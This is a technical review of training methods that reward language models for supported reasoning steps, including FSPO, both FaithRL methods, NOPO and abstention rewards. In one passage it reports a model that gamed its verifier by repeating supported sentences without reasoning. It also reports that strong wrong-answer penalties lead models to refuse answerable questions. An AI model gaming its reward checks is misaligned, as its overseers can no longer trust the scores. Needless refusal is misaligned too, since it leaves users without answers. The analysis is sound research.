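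A model can easily write valid steps that make no progress, such as restating the clues or saying that Berto either goes to Japan or does not. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) therefore uses a solver to check whether each step is valid, whether it is more than a tautology, and whether it adds anything to the steps accepted so far. A final test checks whether the steps and the answer can all be true together. Novelty and consistency each have their own term in the reward, so "Berto goes to Japan" can receive a higher reward than a repeated clue.

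A solver can also fail to reach a verdict. Z3 returns "unknown" when it runs out of time or its methods are incomplete for the problem, and an error when it cannot parse or interpret the input (*Sequent-Prover*, 2026). Neither result means the step is false. A training program that scores both as failures will penalize valid steps that are hard to encode.

Lean, a proof assistant, checks complete proofs written in its own language. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports an attempt to have two 7-billion-parameter models write a Lean proof after each reasoning step. The proofs were brittle and often didn't match the sentences they were meant to prove, and running a prover during training added a lot of computation. The paper adopts a method that is easier for the model, which writes its steps in a structured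 form from which a program can extract the formal statements.

The weak point of every formal check is the translation from sentence to formula. If the translation of Passage A wrongly puts Curie's childhood in Kraków, a solver will still confirm that the Vistula flows through the city where she grew up. Formal checks therefore suit logic puzzles and mathematics, where the question supplies precise premises. They would have suited GRACE's exam questions much better than its multi-hop questions.

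The solver can run before reinforcement learning instead of during it. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses Z3 to label individual steps as valid or invalid, then trains a separate model on the labels. That model can score steps that nobody has translated into logic.

### Process reward models

A model of this sort is a *process reward model*, a neural network trained to score reasoning steps. Running one takes fairly little compute, but getting the labeled steps to train it on takes a lot of work.

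The first large sets of step labels came from people. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had human annotators mark individual steps in solutions to math problems, and collected about 800,000 labels. *Math-Shepherd*, later that year, used no human annotators. It has a model continue a solution from a given step several times and counts how many continuations reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step's estimated score is 0.75.

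These estimates measure whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether it is true. An annotator with Passage A would mark "Curie grew up in Kraków" false, but the step would score highly because most continuations from it would still reach the right answer, the Vistula. A process reward model trained on such labels can therefore reward false steps that lead to the right answer, as an outcome reward does.

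Sampling continuations also takes a lot of compute, though a binary search can reduce the number needed. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, used continuations to find errors for a test set. They labeled a chain as hallucinated only if more than 90 percent of 16 continuations failed from some step onward. To find that step, they tested a cut in the middle of the chain, then repeatedly tested the middle of the half that remained. For a chain of 32 steps, this takes about 5 cuts and 80 continuations, compared with 512 continuations for testing every step.

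Two process reward models from the Qwen family did poorly on the finished test set. Given one hallucinated and one sound chain from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they picked out the hallucinated one between 54 and 66 percent of the time, depending on the subject, where guessing would give 50 percent. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model asked to criticize the reasoning, was right 70 to 75 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping errors that human annotators had failed to notice within three to eight minutes. The test also scored whole chains, so its results don't give an error rate per step.

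Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-GRPO*, use a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to train reasoning models of about the same size. They consider it too expensive to supervise every step separately, noting that this can take over 20 times as many sampled responses as final-answer supervision. Instead, they combine the step scores into one reward for the whole response. If $p_j$ is the score of step $j$, between 0 and 1, and $n$ is the number of steps, the reward is

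$$r = \frac{1}{\ln(n+e)}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,p_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Q_iQ_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Q_iQ_k/T)}$$

Here $Q_i = p_i + 1/\sqrt{i+1}$, with steps counted from zero, and $T$ is 0.3. The double sum is a weighted average of the step scores. The square-root term gives more weight to early steps, and the $p_i$ term gives more weight to steps with high scores.

That second preference is a problem if the aim is to remove fabrication. Suppose the process reward model scores the Kraków response's false first step 0 and its true second step 1. The plain average would be 0.5 and the minimum 0. The weighted average is about 0.95, compared with 1 for a fully sound chain, because nearly all the weight falls on the good step. Li and colleagues object to the minimum because it can overemphasize a detour, but their formula penalizes a fabrication almost as little as a detour.

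The factor $1/\ln(n+e)$ favors short responses. A flawless chain of 20 steps gets 0.32, while a chain of five steps that each score 0.7 gets 0.34. Training a distilled DeepSeek model this way cost $38 and shortened its average reasoning on the 2024 AIME problems from 11,815 to 2,779 tokens, while accuracy rose from 28.7 to 36.7 percent. The average step score on those problems rose from 0.24 to 0.31, but a process reward model supplies that score too, so the increase is weak evidence that the steps became more accurate. Like GRPO, Step-GRPO also gives every part of a response the same credit.

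### Asking the model itself

A model can check its own reasoning without a second model or a set of sources, but small models can be bad at this without special training. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had models predict the score that an automatic checker would give their solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only to solve problems predicted the score correctly 26.8 percent of the time. When the researchers also rewarded correct predictions during training, this rose to 74.5 percent. However, small models get many of these problems wrong, so a model that rejected nearly every solution could also look fairly accurate. The models also judged whole solutions rather than individual steps.

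*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* checks individual steps with a method called SSC-GRPO, which builds on the paper's finding that models often misstate facts they can recall correctly in isolation. If a model can recall a fact, its other responses to the same question should tend to state it correctly. SSC-GRPO therefore compares each step with every other response in the GRPO group. A response that entails the step counts +1, one that contradicts it counts −1, and a neutral one counts 0. The method multiplies these values by 0.8 for responses with a correct answer and by 0.2 for the rest, then adds them up.

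The total slightly changes the step's share of the response's advantage. In a response with a positive advantage, a step whose total is one standard deviation below that response's average gets 5 percent less, and a step one standard deviation above gets 5 percent more. No step can gain or lose more than 20 percent.

The group of eight Curie responses shows how this can go wrong. Response 1 (Warsaw, correct answer) and response 3 (Warsaw, wrong answer) both contradict the Kraków step. If the model judges the other five neutral, the Kraków step totals −0.8 − 0.2 = −1.0. The Warsaw step in response 1 gets +0.2 from response 3 but −0.8 from the Kraków response, whose answer is also correct, for a total of −0.6. The Warsaw step, which is true, therefore scores higher. But the adjustment compares steps only within a response, and in both responses the city is the less consistent of two steps.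 Both city steps drop from +1.73 to about +1.64, so the true one earns no more than the false one.

A group in which most responses name the right city would separate the two better. Even then, the false step in a correct response would keep at least 80 percent of its positive advantage. In the paper's tests, making the adjustment stronger lowered accuracy on a set of competition problems. Raising the 5 percent to 20 percent reduced accuracy from 85.4 to 82.8 percent, and removing both the scaling and the 20 percent limit reduced it to 76.0 percent, below the untrained model's 78.0 percent.

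The consistency verdicts are also less reliable on real reasoning than on SNLI. With GPT-4.1 as the reference, 95 to 97 percent of the models' "entailment" verdicts were right, but only 71 to 76 percent of their "contradiction" verdicts were. A wrong "contradiction" counts against a step that may be true, unlike a wrong "neutral," which leaves the step's total unchanged. The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes in every response, because those responses all agree.

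An instruction-tuned Qwen3 model answered wrongly because it misstated a fact it had learned in 22.8 percent of responses before SSC-GRPO training and 16.9 percent after. Ordinary GRPO might have achieved some of the same reduction, since the comparison is only with the model before training. The figures also leave out false steps in responses that reached correct answers. Compared with GRPO, SSC-GRPO raised the same model's scores on three hallucination tests by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but each training step took about 43 percent longer.

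### Measuring the depth of a step

Sun and colleagues score each reasoning step using the model's internal activity. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and the logit lens converts the state after any layer into a prediction of the next token. Their depth score measures how much the predictions from selected late layers differ from the final one, averaged over the tokens in a step. A high score means the prediction was still changing late in the stack, which they interpret as deeper reasoning.

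Sun and colleagues tested this interpretation by adding an irrelevant remark to each of 300 grade-school math problems. Steps that went wrong because of the remark had lower depth scores than other steps. When the score jumped to an extremely high level, the new step also often introduced an error, though the step before it was often right. They call this pattern overthinking.

Their training method, GRPO-R, turns the score into a reward through *potential-based shaping*:

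$$\bar r_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The original reward $r_t$ is zero until the final answer. The potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each point in the response. Here that number is the negative of the depth score, and it is zero at the end. The discount $\gamma$ is 1. For three steps with depth scores of 2, 3 and 1, the extra rewards are 2 − 3 = −1, 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 − 0 = 1.

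GRPO-R bases each token's advantage on the rewards for its own step and all later ones. The extra rewards add up to 2 from the first step onward, 3 from the second, and 1 from the third, which are the steps' original depth scores. Tokens in steps with higher depth scores therefore get a larger advantage. If the algorithm added the depth score to the reward at every step, a model could increase its total reward by writing more steps. With shaping, the intermediate amounts cancel, and the whole response gains only the score of its first step.

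In the classical theory, this cancellation guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best. The guarantee doesn't fully hold for GRPO-R, because it subtracts the group's mean reward at every step, which makes the total depend on the number of steps again. The paper also gives two different rules for overthinking. The main text sets depth scores above a threshold to zero, while the appendix caps them at the threshold. An overthinking step would get no bonus under the first rule and the largest possible bonus under the second.

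Sun and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,000 math problems. On competition math, the DeepSeek model's accuracy was 77.0 percent with GRPO and 78.8 percent with GRPO-R. On the hardest set of graduate-level science questions, it was 35.9 percent with GRPO and 41.4 percent with GRPO-R, but on the largest set GRPO-R was slightly lower, at 35.7 percent compared with 35.9. These figures are for final answers, so they don't show whether the steps became more truthful. The score requires access to the model's internal states, and it doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so a step in which the model computed "Kraków" at a moderate depth would also earn the bonus.

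### Learning only from failures

Some checks are much more reliable when they reject something than when they pass it. Tests can expose a bug in a program but can't prove the program correct. Likewise, a step that contradicts Passage A is unsupported, but a step can be unsound even when the check finds no contradiction. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks one-sided and measures several of them on complete solutions. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

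| Check | Rejected solutions that were wrong (%) | Passed solutions that were wrong (%) | Wrong solutions caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests programs | 100 | 20.7 | 91.3 |
| Public tests, TACO programs | 100 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| Format and allowed values, logic puzzles | 100 | 73.0 | 34.8 |
| The model itself, olympiad problems | 95.8 | 46.3 | 12.5 |

The TACO tests pass about 12 percent of wrong programs, close to the 10 percent in the example at the start of this section. Yet nearly two thirds of the programs that pass are wrong, because the model rarely succeeds at these tasks. The figures in the table imply that only about 6 percent of its programs were right.

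The last row shows results for a deliberately cautious prompt, which instructed the model to reject a solution only after finding a specific error that changes the answer, and to pass anything ambiguous. The model's rejections were almost always right, but it missed seven out of eight errors.

GRPO treats a pass as a success, so with checks like these it rewards many wrong solutions. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) lowers the probability of rejected responses and gives no direct reward to the others. For a group of $G$ responses, of which $c$ pass, it minimizes

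$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ \text{rejected}}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta\Delta_i}\right)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the log of the response's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The downward push is strong while a rejected response is about as likely as it was originally, and fades as the response becomes rarer.

The factor $c/G$ addresses a different problem. Rejecting a response lowers its probability but doesn't control which other responses become more likely. If some responses in the group passed, the probability may shift toward a better response, but if all of them failed, it may shift toward a new mistake, so NOPO skips the group. The total push away from failed responses is greatest when half the group fails.

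If a check rejected the six wrong answers in the Curie group, NOPO would penalize them with a factor of 2/8. It would not directly reward or penalize the Kraków response, which gets an advantage of +1.73 under GRPO, and it would not reward the sound response either.

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on code, logic and math. They trained and tested on the same problems but withheld the full answer checks during training. With 16 attempts per problem, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 52.9 percent on average after NOPO and 48.9 percent after GRPO. With a single attempt, GRPO was ahead, scoring 37.2 percent on CodeContests against 26.9 for NOPO and 25.0 for the untrained model. With 512 attempts, NOPO scored 67.0 percent, the untrained model 51.1 and GRPO 48.5. NOPO therefore preserved a wider range of solutions than GRPO but did little to make any one response more reliable.

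The advantage also carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests, the NOPO model solved an average of 29.5 percent of the problems in three other programming sets with 16 attempts, compared with 23.3 percent for GRPO. But NOPO needs a check that catches a good share of the failures. On the olympiad problems, where the models caught only 9 to 13 percent of their own wrong solutions, NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.5 points lower with the 8-billion-parameter model.

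## How do rewards for supported steps work, and how much do they help?

A verdict on a sentence affects training only when the algorithm turns it into an update for that sentence's tokens. Three algorithms do this in different ways: FSPO, from Li and Ng, and two unrelated methods both called FaithRL. In the developers' own tests, models trained with each method did better than the untrained models. But when other teams trained models with FSPO, the gains on the same hallucination tests were much smaller, and plain GRPO sometimes did better.

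### From verdicts to updates

FSPO stands for Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization. It splits the reasoning into sentences and uses HHEM-2.1 to compare each one with the source passages. A sentence's verdict $v_j$ is 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, so a remark such as "Wait" costs nothing. (The paper doesn't give the cutoffs that turn HHEM-2.1's single score into three verdicts.) The reward for a response with $N$ sentences is the answer reward, 1 or 0, plus the average verdict:

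$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j$$

GRPO converts this into an advantage $A$ for the whole response. FSPO then adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence:

$$A_j = \begin{cases} v_j\,|A| & \text{if } v_j = 1 \text{ or } -1\\ A & \text{if } v_j = 0 \end{cases}$$

Training therefore makes supported sentences more likely and contradicted ones less likely, whatever the final answer. The response's score determines only how large the change is and whether neutral sentences become more or less likely.

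This solves the Kraków problem but can make a wrong answer more likely. In the group of eight Curie responses, response 1 gets 1 for its answer and 1 for its reasoning. The Kraków response gets 1 for its answer and 0 for its reasoning, which has one supported sentence and one contradicted one. Response 3, which wrongly answers "the Seine," gets 0 for its answer but 1 for its reasoning, because the passages support all three of its sentences. If the verdicts within each of responses 4 to 8 cancel out, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and five zeros, and the advantages are +2.12, +0.71, +0.71 and −0.71 for each of the last five. "Kraków" now gets −0.71, while "Warsaw" gets +2.83 in total. But the formula adjusts only the reasoning, so the answer "Seine" keeps its response's advantage of +0.71 and becomes more likely.

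FSPO also needs the responses in a group to differ. If all eight are identical, $A$ is zero and the verdicts have no effect, even if every sentence is false.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *FaithRL* that a model can pass this kind of check with true but irrelevant sentences. Their verifier compares each sentence with a short list of the facts needed for the answer, not with the passages as a whole. For the Curie question, the list would be "Curie grew up in Warsaw" and "The Vistula flows through Warsaw." A large model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes the list from sub-questions and answers supplied with the training data. It then gives each sentence a verdict of 1 if the list supports it and 0 otherwise. It is also instructed to give plans and restatements a 0.

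The method multiplies the response's advantage by a weight for each sentence:

$$w_j = \begin{cases} \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,v_j & \text{if } A > 0\\ \alpha + (1-\alpha)(1-v_j) & \text{if } A \le 0 \end{cases}$$

If α is 1, every weight is 1 and the verdicts have no effect. Gui and colleagues got their best results with α at 0, which gives a weight of 0 to unsupported sentences in successful responses and to supported sentences in failed ones. In the Curie group, "Kraków" would get 0 instead of +1.73, while "Warsaw" would keep its +1.73 in response 1 and get 0 instead of −0.58 in response 3. The false city still gets no penalty, because the method can make a fabricated step less likely only when the response containing it scores below average.

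Nie and colleagues' FaithRL also changes which responses the model learns from. HHEM-2.1 finds the first unsupported sentence in the reasoning. The algorithm discards that sentence and everything after it, and the model continues from the supported sentences that remain. Both the original response and the new one go into the group. If every sentence is supported, the model writes another response from scratch, so that every question still produces 16 responses.

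Suppose the original response scored −1 and the new one +1. The two responses are identical up to the last supported sentence, and this shared opening gets −1 in one and +1 in the other, which average to zero. The discarded ending gets −1 and its replacement gets +1. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the algorithm resampled 17.3 percent of the time, and the new response scored higher in 83.2 percent of those cases. However, 61.2 percent of the new responses still contained unsupported statements, compared with 88.3 percent of the original ones.

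The reward for each sentence also depends on the final answer:

$$r_j = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\ -1 & \text{if the answer is right but the sentence is unsupported}\\ \max(0,\ 1 - 0.2L_j) - \rho & \text{if the answer is right and the sentence is supported} \end{cases}$$

The two penalties in the last line discourage padding. $L_j$ is 0 for a sentence with new content. For a near-copy of an earlier sentence, it is the number of near-copies of that sentence so far, so the first repeat earns 0.8 and the fifth earns nothing. The penalty $\rho$ applies when the response repeats too many word sequences. No reward can fall below −1. The algorithm then subtracts the average reward of all tokens in the group to get the advantage.

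Nie and colleagues added the penalty for near-copies because their model had learned to exploit the verifier by repeating supported statements. When asked which of two films had the earlier-born director, it repeated who had directed each film and that this agreed with the information provided. The passages supported these sentences, but the model never compared the two birth dates in its reasoning.

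The penalty doesn't discourage padding when most responses in a group are wrong. The average reward is then below zero, so a padded sentence with a reward of 0 is above average and becomes more likely.

### One response, two possible answers

Suppose a response to the Curie question has four sentences of reasoning. The second contradicts Passage A, which gives the year as 1891. The model might then return to reasoning about Warsaw and correctly answer "the Vistula," or continue on the tangent and answer "the Seine."

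The table shows the update for each sentence, first with the right answer and then with the wrong one. For simplicity, the response's advantage is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, α is 0, and the average reward in Nie and colleagues' method is 0.

| Sentence | Status | FSPO (right / wrong) | Gui and colleagues (right / wrong) | Nie and colleagues (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
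| Curie grew up in Warsaw. | Supported and needed | +1 / +1 | +1 / 0 | +1 / −1 |
| She moved to Paris in 1881. | Contradicted | −1 / −1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / −1 |
| Now I need to find the river. | Plan | +1 / −1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / −1 |
| The Seine flows through Paris. | Supported but not needed | +1 / +1 | 0 / −1 | +1 / −1 |

When the answer is wrong, FSPO still reinforces both supported sentences, including the one about the Seine that led to the error. Gui and colleagues' method penalizes every sentence except the one about Warsaw. Nie and colleagues' reward penalizes all four sentences, including the true and necessary first one, but their resampling can make up for this. The algorithm would cut the response after "Warsaw" and try again. If the new attempt reached the correct answer, the Vistula, the first sentence would get +1 there, bringing its total to zero.

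When the answer is right, the methods differ most in how they treat the plan. FSPO treats it as neutral and gives it some of the credit for the right answer, while Gui and colleagues' method ignores it. Nie and colleagues' verifier has only two verdicts, so if it doesn't find support for the plan in the passages, the plan gets the same −1 as a fabricated date.

### FSPO's gains and where the test questions came from

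Li and Ng trained three models on about 8,500 math problems and 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two collections of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia passages. They applied FSPO's sentence checks only to the multi-hop questions, about a fifth of the data, and used ordinary GRPO for the math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct or truthful answers before and after training.

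| Model | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.2 → 58.4 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 65.2 → 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 73.2 → 89.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7 → 67.1 | 26.4 → 41.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 77.5 → 86.2 |

These gains include whatever ordinary GRPO would have achieved on the same data. Li and Ng compare FSPO with GRPO only in learning curves for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, where FSPO stayed ahead on HaluEval and on a set of competition problems. It also stayed ahead of a version that added the average verdict to the reward without adjusting individual sentences, which suggests that the adjustment helps. Accuracy on HaluEval improved with up to 2,000 multi-hop questions, but runs with 4,000 and 8,000 did worse.

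None of these tests measures whether the reasoning is supported. In a separate analysis, FSPO's reasoning got higher factuality scores than GRPO's at a similar length. But the only judge Li and Ng name for this analysis is HHEM-2.1, the verifier that also supplied the rewards.

The largest gain, 35 points on HaluEval, needs a closer look because the test and the training data share a source. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took HaluEval's 10,000 questions from the training set of HotpotQA and had ChatGPT write a plausible wrong answer to each.

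Memorized questions can't explain much of the gain. Li and Ng drew their 2,000 training questions from a collection in which a little over half came from HotpotQA, so they would have trained on about 1,120 HotpotQA questions. Even if all of these were also in HaluEval, they would make up only 11 percent of the test. HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, so if the two samples were independent, only about 100 questions would be in both.

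A more serious concern is that answer length may affect the HaluEval scores. The instructions to ChatGPT allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one. *Chainpoll* (2023), a paper on detecting hallucinations, reports that the invented answers were typically much longer than the genuine ones, and it left HaluEval out of its tests partly because of problems like this. FSPO gives credit only for an answer that fully matches the reference, and HotpotQA's reference answers are usually short. Training could therefore have taught the models to prefer short answers, which would raise their HaluEval scores without improving their factual knowledge. A preference for long answers might likewise explain why some untrained models scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Li and Ng don't report what score a model would get by always choosing the shorter answer.

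The gains on TruthfulQA and HalluQA are smaller but don't have this problem, because the model writes its own answers and the questions don't come from HotpotQA.

### More supported steps, or fewer steps?

Gui and colleagues measured the reasoning more directly. They trained two models on MuSiQue-Full, whose questions require two to four facts and sometimes can't be answered from the passages supplied. They tested the models on MuSiQue-Full and on versions of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA with some of the necessary passages removed. They counted an abstention as correct if the question was unanswerable, and defined a hallucination as a wrong final answer rather than a false step.

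| Model | Result | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | Gui and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct | 62.3 | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Hallucinated | 30.4 | 16.1 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct | 67.8 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucinated | 16.2 | 14.4 | 7.3 |

Much of the improvement over GRPO comes from a different outcome reward, which penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions. With that reward in place, weighting the sentences lowered the Qwen model's hallucination rate from 8.8 to 7.3 percent and raised its share of correct responses from 79.8 to 82.4 percent. The weighting adds little computation, since the whole method used 13.7 percent more GPU time than GRPO.

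The effect on the reasoning looks much larger. During training, the share of supported steps in the Qwen model's responses rose from 51.4 to 82.5 percent, while GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. However, the same 70-billion-parameter judge supplied both the rewards and the measurements. It also counts plans and restatements as unsupported, so a model could raise its score by leaving them out.

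Another check in the paper is hard to reconcile with this rise. Gui and colleagues had the judge assess responses to 39,876 MuSiQue questions before and after training. The number of responses that used all the necessary evidence rose from 10,288 to 15,392, but the number whose reasoning was strictly supported throughout fell from 14,355 to 10,208. They use these counts to test the paper's theoretical assumptions and don't discuss the fall.

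The improvement carried over to mathematics, which was not part of the training. For the grade-school problems in GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH500, the judge compared each step with a reference solution.

| Test | Training | Correct answers (%) | Supported steps | Unsupported steps | Share supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GRPO | 72.3 | 3,867 | 1,861 | 67.5 |
| GSM8K | Gui and colleagues | 86.9 | 3,584 | 1,254 | 74.1 |
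| MATH500 | GRPO | 46.6 | 1,441 | 1,750 | 45.2 |
| MATH500 | Gui and colleagues | 53.6 | 1,098 | 1,000 | 52.3 |

The share of supported steps rose because the model wrote less. It wrote fewer supported steps than the GRPO model on both tests, but unsupported steps fell by a larger percentage, 33 percent on GSM8K and 43 percent on MATH500. Some of the omitted unsupported steps may have been fabrications, and others may have been plans or valid steps that the reference solution doesn't contain.

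The gain also appeared only in responses with correct answers. When the answer was wrong, 42.6 percent of steps on GSM8K were supported, compared with 55.4 percent for GRPO, and on MATH500 the figure was 41.0 percent for both. The paper gives no scores for the untrained model on these problems, so part of the difference in accuracy could be because GRPO training on multi-hop questions made the model worse at mathematics.

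### Resampling in small models

Nie and colleagues worked with much smaller models, which make more unsupported statements. They trained the models on 8,000 questions from the same two collections as FSPO and tested them on five sets of questions with source passages. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the passages supported each final answer. Accuracy measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer. Both figures in the table are averages over the five sets.

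| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | FSPO | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supported answers (%) | 66.2 | 77.3 | 69.5 | 79.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy | 44.9 | 38.7 | 54.2 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Supported answers (%) | 81.3 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy | 60.2 | 63.7 | 61.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Supported answers (%) | 90.1 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
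| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 73.7 |

Their method came first on both measures for all three models. This result is more convincing than a score from the training verifier, because Qwen3-32B was not used in the rewards. The reasoning also improved. In responses that answered news questions correctly, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0 to 7.5 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 8.3 to 5.4 percent for Qwen3-1.7B.

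Resampling, in which the model practices continuing from its last supported sentence, seems to matter more than the step rewards. When Nie and colleagues removed it from the training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of supported answers dropped from 79.8 to 67.2 percent, barely above the untrained model's 66.2. Accuracy dropped from 62.3 to 54.3 percent, close to FSPO's accuracy. Without resampling, the step rewards and penalties still made answers more accurate but did little for support. Removing the penalty for near-copies lowered support by only 1.9 points and accuracy by 1.2.

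Replacing the HHEM-2.1 verifier with Qwen3-8B, a larger general-purpose model, lowered the share of supported answers by 3.4 to 8.1 percentage points across the three models. HHEM-2.1 still made mistakes, with a precision of 86 percent and a recall of 83 percent against human labels on 200 responses.

Training with resampling was sometimes faster than with GRPO. Qwen3-1.7B took 29.3 GPU hours with resampling and 35.6 with GRPO, because it generated an average of 231 tokens per sample instead of 1,805. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which triggered the penalty for near-copies more often, took 32.9 hours with resampling and 23.5 with GRPO.

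### What happened when other teams used FSPO

Two teams tested FSPO on HaluEval and TruthfulQA, where Li and Ng had reported large gains. The results for the first three models in the table come from *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, which used the same data and settings for every method. The last row comes from Nie and colleagues. Each cell gives the scores of the untrained model, GRPO and FSPO, in that order.

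| Model | HaluEval (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.0 / 51.1 / 54.3 | 18.5 / 19.6 / 18.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.0 / 69.8 / 73.4 | 45.9 / 54.5 / 49.1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 65.3 / 69.8 / 68.9 | 35.5 / 40.3 / 41.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.9 / 50.9 / 48.9 | 34.6 / 33.3 / 37.1 |

FSPO raised HaluEval scores by 3 to 8 points over the untrained models, compared with 26 to 35 points in the original paper. GRPO alone raised them by 3 to 5 points. FSPO beat GRPO for two of the four models on each test, with a largest lead of 3.8 points and a largest deficit of 5.4 points.

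The Llama results suggest that the original gains were so large because the starting score was so low. Li and Ng's Llama model went from 36.7 to 67.1 percent on HaluEval, while the one in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* went from 65.3 to 68.9. The models finished less than 2 points apart despite starting almost 29 points apart. The comparison isn't exact because they are different versions of Llama. But 36.7 percent is well below chance, and almost any training on short factual answers might correct the format errors or bias behind such a score.

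In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, FSPO beat GRPO by 0.9 to 1.4 points on HotpotQA with all three models. Some of FSPO's training questions came from HotpotQA.

Gui and colleagues ran FSPO's official code on their own questions and got opposite results for their two models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FSPO's hallucination rate was 18.3 percent, higher than GRPO's (14.4 percent) and the untrained model's (16.2 percent). The increase came mainly from HotpotQA questions with a missing passage. The untrained model answered 20.8 percent of these when it should have abstained, and the FSPO model answered 36.0 percent.

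On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, FSPO had a lower hallucination rate than GRPO (11.8 percent compared with 16.1 percent), partly because it answered fewer questions. It wrongly abstained on 15.2 percent of all questions, compared with 3.2 percent for GRPO, and gave fewer correct responses (73.0 percent compared with 80.7 percent).

The ranking also changed with the model in Nie and colleagues' tests on questions with passages. With R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, FSPO was 15.5 points more accurate than GRPO, but its share of supported answers was 7.8 points lower. With Qwen3-1.7B, the two were about equally accurate, and FSPO's share of supported answers was 8.4 points higher.

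These experiments may not show FSPO at its best. All three teams were presenting competing methods, so they had less reason to tune FSPO carefully. Gui and colleagues also raised the batch size from 8 to 128, and Nie and colleagues rewrote the prompt so that the model could see the passages. None of the teams retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the model with the 35-point gain. Still, FSPO's ranking depends so much on the model and settings that it needs to be compared with GRPO again wherever a developer plans to use it.

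The evidence for the two FaithRL methods comes mainly from their developers' own tests, which measure different things. Gui and colleagues' judge checks whether a step contributes a fact needed for the answer, while Nie and colleagues' judge checks whether the passages support the answer. The sentence "The Seine flows through Paris" would fail the first check, even though Passage C supports it. So a percentage of supported steps from one paper can't be compared with a percentage of supported answers from the other.

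It is also unclear how much these rewards would help larger models. None of these teams trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and Li and Ng cite the cost of training models with 14 or 32 billion. In Nie and colleagues' results, the share of supported answers rose by 13.6 points in the model that began at 66.2 percent, but by only 1.3 points in the one that began at 90.1 percent. A larger model that already stays close to its sources may therefore have little to gain on questions this easy.

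## Should the reward pay a model for saying it does not know?

A model should at least get a higher reward for saying "I don't know" than for giving a wrong answer. If both get zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Researchers have tried several rewards that penalize wrong answers, and these can cut the number of wrong answers by half or more. But the trained models also refuse some questions they could have answered, and if the penalty is large enough, a model may refuse almost everything.

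### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess on an exam. If a model has no idea when someone's birthday is, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, guessing therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the possible answers.

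Most tests work this way. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know." They propose that each question state a confidence target *t* and that each wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9 points, and a target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for the second case, which corresponds to a target of two thirds.)

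The same calculation applies to a training reward. Suppose a right answer earns *a*, abstaining earns *s*, and a wrong answer costs *w*. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, it earns *qa* − (1 − *q*)*w* on average. This equals *s* at the break-even confidence

$$q^* = \frac{s+w}{a+w}$$

Above *q\** answering pays better, and below it abstaining does.

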